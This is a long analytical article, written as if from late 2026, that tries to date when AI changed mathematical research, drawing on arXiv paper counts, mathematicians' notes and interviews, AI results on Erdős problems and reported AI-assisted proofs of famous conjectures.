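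For arXiv as a whole, the best model has two bends after the pandemic. The first, in mid-2022, comes from the boom in AI research within computer science. The second falls between December 2025 and February 2026. Adding a third bend anywhere from January 2023 to November 2025 made the model's score worse, so the total shows no detectable break in spring 2025 or around the Olympiad.

For mathematics alone, the best date for a break in the trend is March 2026, and only April fits almost as well. Mathematicians posted 32% more papers in May than a year earlier, 79% more in August and 108% more in September, when the total reached 8,203. These figures exclude papers also listed under computer science. Two-thirds of the growth between the two Septembers came from an increase in the number of authors, and only 18% from authors writing more papers each.

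Contaldi attributes the second break to the models that companies released in late 2025 for extended autonomous work. The timing fits, and fields that depend on reasoning and writing grew more than experimental ones. But in one survey, mathematicians were the least likely group to have taken up a popular AI coding agent by February 2026, though their output rose the most. Contaldi concludes that how well the tools do a field's main task matters more than how many people use a particular product. Mathematicians may also have preferred chatbots to coding agents.

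Papers appear after the work behind them, so a break in March means that people had already changed how they worked. Wagner's overnight AlphaEvolve run for Ellenberg's team was in October 2025, and the preprint came out on 3 January 2026. A similar lag of about three months would put the work behind the March break in December, soon after the new models arrived. Tracing the break back to the Olympiad would require a lag of eight months, which is normal for a mathematics paper but rather long for people who had found a tool that did weeks of work in a day.

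One of Contaldi's results points to an earlier change. The share of mathematics papers with a single author was steady from January 2022 to November 2025, averaging 29%, and reached 38% by September 2026. The best-fitting date for the start of this rise is September 2025, with a plausible range from July to November. A mathematician who can try out ideas on a good model may need a co-author less, so this is the best statistical evidence for a change in practice soon after the Olympiad.

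This is still weak evidence that the Olympiad was the cause. The range also includes the releases of GPT-5 in August and some of the autonomous models in November. The share of single-author papers also began to rise in condensed matter physics and quantitative biology in about November or December, and the Olympiad is unlikely to have led many biologists to change how they worked.

Neither study measures attention, and the counts can't show how good the additional papers are or which of them involved AI. For Contaldi's own paper, Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, did the analysis and wrote a first draft in under four hours. Contaldi gave it about 60 instructions and comments, and estimates that the work would otherwise have taken at least a week.

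### One mathematician's notes, a year apart

Aaron Pixton, an algebraic geometer at the University of Michigan, wrote down how useful he found language models in August 2025 and again in August 2026. The notes describe only his own work, but he wrote each set at the time, so hindsight can't have changed his account of 2025.

Pixton wrote *Large Language Models in Math* (2025) a few weeks after the Olympiad. He had experimented with the models for three years and knew they could now solve a decent number of Olympiad problems. He found them helpful for writing code, searching the literature and formatting documents, but unhelpful for proofs, reading papers and learning mathematics.

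Pixton objected mainly to the work of checking the models' proofs. A human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, while in a model's proof any line may be false. One model split a problem into cases for odd and even n, then wrote in the even case that n/2 was odd, which is false for numbers such as 4 and 8. Pixton also thought that the models used only standard techniques and never an idea suited to the particular problem.

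A year later, in *Large Language Models in Math*, Pixton (2026) reports that he uses the models fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%. The biggest improvement was in what he calls sanity checking. When he reaches a statement he doesn't fully understand, he writes it out carefully and asks a model whether he has missed a simple proof or counterexample. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask before a break.

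The models still hadn't been much use for solving his problems. Many of these are open-ended, such as finding a good formula for something, and he thinks models are worse at these than at proving or disproving a given statement. Recently, a model gave him a proof in four steps. The first contained a small observation he had missed. The other three relied on believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications, and he spent a few days trying to repair them before he found a better argument himself.

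Pixton says 2026 was the year some conversations with models became a net benefit to his understanding of mathematics. He had known about the models' Olympiad ability since the previous summer, but it had not led him to use them for proofs. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta that two-thirds of his working time involved AI, but he works on different problems and had close contact with Google DeepMind.

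Pixton's moderate use seems to have been fairly typical even in the summer of 2026. A reporter interviewed more than 20 mathematicians in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Many found AI helpful in limited ways, most often for learning about techniques from unfamiliar fields. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct an example that would have been very hard to find otherwise, but it was one part of a larger project. The heaviest user, a graduate student who paid $200 a month, still chose the project and the methods before asking a model to fill in details. The reporter judged that the field's basic structure would survive if AI stopped improving then.

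The counts and the interviews therefore both date the change in mathematicians' practice later than Quanta did. Some mathematicians changed how they worked in the second half of 2025, but the numbers became large only in 2026.

### Small open problems, then a famous one

For capability, the best date depends on the type of problem. Spring 2025 is a reasonable choice for problems whose answers a program can score, because AlphaEvolve was already improving on published constructions before the Olympiad. July 2025 is the better date for proofs in English, even if Burnham was right that the five solutions needed little creativity. A later date fits open questions that require a proof.

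On an Epoch AI podcast in January 2026, Daniel Litt was asked for the hardest problem that AI could solve. He answered that basically every leading model had earned gold on the latest Olympiad, and that this was a good baseline. Companies were now selling models with an ability that only unreleased models had shown the previous July. But Litt, a mathematician who followed the subject closely, still thought that contest problems were roughly the limit.

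AI was beginning to solve minor open problems at about the same time. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes a website that the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023 to collect the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left thousands of them in his papers and letters. The problems vary widely in difficulty, and many had attracted little attention.

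In December 2025, two friends in their early twenties, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, began giving batches of these problems to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problems as easier than they were. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted what they thought was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977.

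By 4 January they had solved another problem, about when certain numbers are divisible by others, and this time nobody could find an earlier proof. They used Harmonic's Aristotle to confirm the logic. Barreto is an undergraduate, and Price, who left college without a degree, says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the solutions he gets. In October, Ryu had needed his own expertise to get a proof out of ChatGPT. His problem was probably harder, but the comparison suggests that by the end of the year people could get new proofs from public models with much less knowledge.

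Larger searches give a rough idea of how fast the systems improved after that. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. It solved four (0.6%) and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another DeepMind team solved nine out of 353 (2.5%). On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. According to Leech and colleagues, the company counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234, or 6% of the 4,000. The sets of problems differed, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's problems were supposed to be major ones, which makes its higher rate more impressive.

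The result with the strongest claim to mark a change in what AI could do came between those searches. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A well-chosen square grid gives more, by a factor that grows with n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n<sup>1 + ε</sup> once n is large enough. The model found an infinite family of arrangements with more than n<sup>1 + δ</sup> pairs, for some fixed δ > 0.

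The construction used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to this problem. OpenAI published it with comments from nine leading mathematicians. Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, and that no earlier AI proof came close. Mathematicians improved on the result within weeks, and four of them used related techniques to disprove another old conjecture of Erdős's for real numbers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats the unit distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research.

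Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, puts the decisive month two months later. On 10 July, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a publicly available model, proved the cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour. The roughly 50-year-old conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single line is removed, it has a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. Later that month, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 statement about when a function built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results from Astra, an unreleased model. At OpenAI's prices for an existing model, finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000.

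May is a better date than July for the first important result, but July better marks when such results became common and people outside the companies could produce them. Both months are about a year after the Olympiad.

### The feature's expectations and what happened

Kakaes's feature came out on 13 April 2026, five weeks before the unit distance result. The expectations in it therefore show how far well-informed people thought AI had come just before the most impressive results.

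Kakaes wrote that no single new result was "a world-beating breakthrough", which was fair at the time but out of date by the end of the summer. On 23 August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which means, roughly, that small pieces of it can be described with complex numbers so that the descriptions fit together smoothly. Kakaes explains that mathematicians had been trying to settle the question since 1947, and that an influential 1996 paper had claimed that no such structure could exist. Alpöge's announcement came with a paper of nearly 100 pages, written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid called the paper "so poorly written that it will take a while to check."

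In September, OpenAI's mathematicians reported a major result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize question was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The mathematicians said that 10,000 AI agents working under their direction had found a singularity, a case in which it does not.

Tao had told Kakaes that mathematics is like a mountain range. People climb one step at a time but can plan a route to the top of Everest. He compared the AI models of the time to jumping robots that could sometimes clear a six-foot wall no human could climb, but could not plan a long route. He imagined that their jumps might grow to ten or a hundred feet and still leave them far from the top of Everest. On 20 November, seven months after the feature, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis.

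Tao was talking about the models that existed when Kakaes interviewed him, and he may have been right about them. The mistake was expecting his description to hold for longer than it did. The Riemann result doesn't show that a model can plan a whole proof by itself, because an expert mathematician worked on it with Claude.

Igor Pak of UCLA doubted that AI could make any progress on questions such as whether π + e is a rational number, and thought they would stay open for centuries. Nobody can confirm this forecast for a very long time, but a single AI proof would refute it. His general reason, that such problems are beyond AI, is much less persuasive after the events of 2026.

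Litt expected that "surely in 20 years" AI would produce mathematics better than every human mathematician's in many measurable ways. Twenty years was an upper limit, so faster progress doesn't contradict his prediction. By December AI had arguably passed people on one important measure, finding solutions to open problems, but it was still doing badly on others, such as writing a proof that a specialist can follow. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, predicts in Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) that AI will be better than mathematicians at doing mathematics within two years.

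The interviewees who extrapolated from the rate of progress made the most accurate predictions. Ryu told Quanta Magazine that a year later, after two or three more model releases, there would be "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI." Those discoveries came in much less than a year. Tao predicted that mathematicians would be able to work on thousands of problems at once and study the results statistically, and OpenAI's October release fairly closely matches that prediction.

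djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tried to measure how unusual these months were. Nobody has an official list of the most important open problems, so djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them and then counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved in each period. In the six months before December 2026, the number was 32. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 put together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

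Mentions measure how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which isn't quite the same as its difficulty or importance. The ranking probably favours problems with well-known names, and AI companies have an incentive to work on those because solving them attracts more press coverage. Still, only a very large bias could produce 32 solutions in an otherwise normal half-year.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. This doesn't support the view of some mathematicians, who suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, as in the unit distance and Jacobian problems. Leech and colleagues found that counterexamples made up almost the same share, 21%, of the results in OpenAI's October release. The share was higher in the papers that Jin and colleagues examined, where 181 of the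 510 named problems that authors said they had fully resolved, or 35%, ended in a disproof. Those papers came from the spring and summer, so the suspicion may have had more basis then.

djbinder's count covers six months, starting in about June 2026. If the turning point is when AI became able to solve the problems mathematicians talk about most, it came nearly a year after Quanta's date.

### A date that kept moving

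The change in mathematicians' opinions is harder to date because nobody seems to have polled them regularly. Their public reactions give some idea of when it happened, though these come from the people who felt strongly enough to write.

OpenAI's release of 6 October drew the strongest reactions on record. The next day, *The Mathocalypse* (2026), a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, gave the event its popular name. Within days, the blog Proofs and Prompts collected more than a hundred signed responses, which it published as *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Tim Santens said he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer had used his favourite trick, replacing a geometric shape with an object from another field, in several unexpected places. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems.

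A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, and Aaronson, who disagreed with its statement, stressed that its members did not speak for the whole profession. A dispute over a planned student event at Caltech shows how evenly opinion was split. The organisers wanted 100 teams to spend 40 hours solving open problems with AI. About 2,000 people signed a letter against it, and another 2,000 applied to take part or judge, Kakaes reports. By then very few mathematicians can have been ignoring AI, but they had not agreed on how to respond to it.

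Writers who tried to date the change disagreed too, and their answers depended on when they were writing.

| Written | Source | When the change came |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Quanta Magazine, Kakaes's feature | Summer 2025 |
| July 2026 | Quanta Magazine, profile of Tsimerman | Early 2026 |
| August 2026 | Quanta Magazine, on the Erdős problems | Winter 2025–26 for minor problems, May 2026 for an important one |
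| August 2026 | Alberto | First signs in May 2026, then July |
| October 2026 | Aaronson | The release of 6 October |
| December 2026 | djbinder | "The last few months" |

Quanta's own articles differ on when the change happened. Its profile of Tsimerman states that AI was still struggling with high-school competition problems "as recently as 2025". That was true in spring 2025 but not after July, and the profile omits that July's Olympiad results were what Quanta had called the tipping point three months earlier. Its August article reports that many mathematicians saw the unit distance result and the ones that followed as a "phase transition" in what AI could do.

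Some mathematicians also changed what they did. Noga Alon of Princeton, who had solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve them once AI began to do so. Tsimerman stopped taking graduate students because he feared they would train for a career that might no longer exist, and he left academia for OpenAI. In April, Kakaes had written that nobody he interviewed thought AI would replace mathematicians. By July, a new Fields medallist was warning that it might, though Yu Deng, who received the medal the same week, still expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them.

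Kakaes's own view also changed. In September 2026 he wrote that while he was reporting the feature, from the autumn of 2025 into early 2026, "Fundamental change had not yet arrived", although he had become convinced that it was coming. This is hard to reconcile with the headline *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*. Editors often write headlines, so Kakaes may not have chosen this one, and the feature's opening claim of a tipping point is easier to defend, since a tipping point can come before the change it leads to. But he also wrote in the feature that mathematicians were soon doing in a day what had once taken weeks or months. For anyone who worked that way, the change had arrived. The two statements are consistent only if Kakaes meant a small number of early adopters, as the counts of papers suggest.

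He was also writing in the same month as the Navier–Stokes result, which would make almost anything from 2025 look minor. Kakaes blames his earlier doubts on a poor intuition for exponential growth, or repeated doubling. If AI's mathematical ability has grown that way, there is no natural turning point, because at every date the latest progress is larger than all the progress before it. This would explain why most of these writers chose an event from the previous few months. Kakaes may have done the same, since the Olympiad was only a few months old when he began his reporting.
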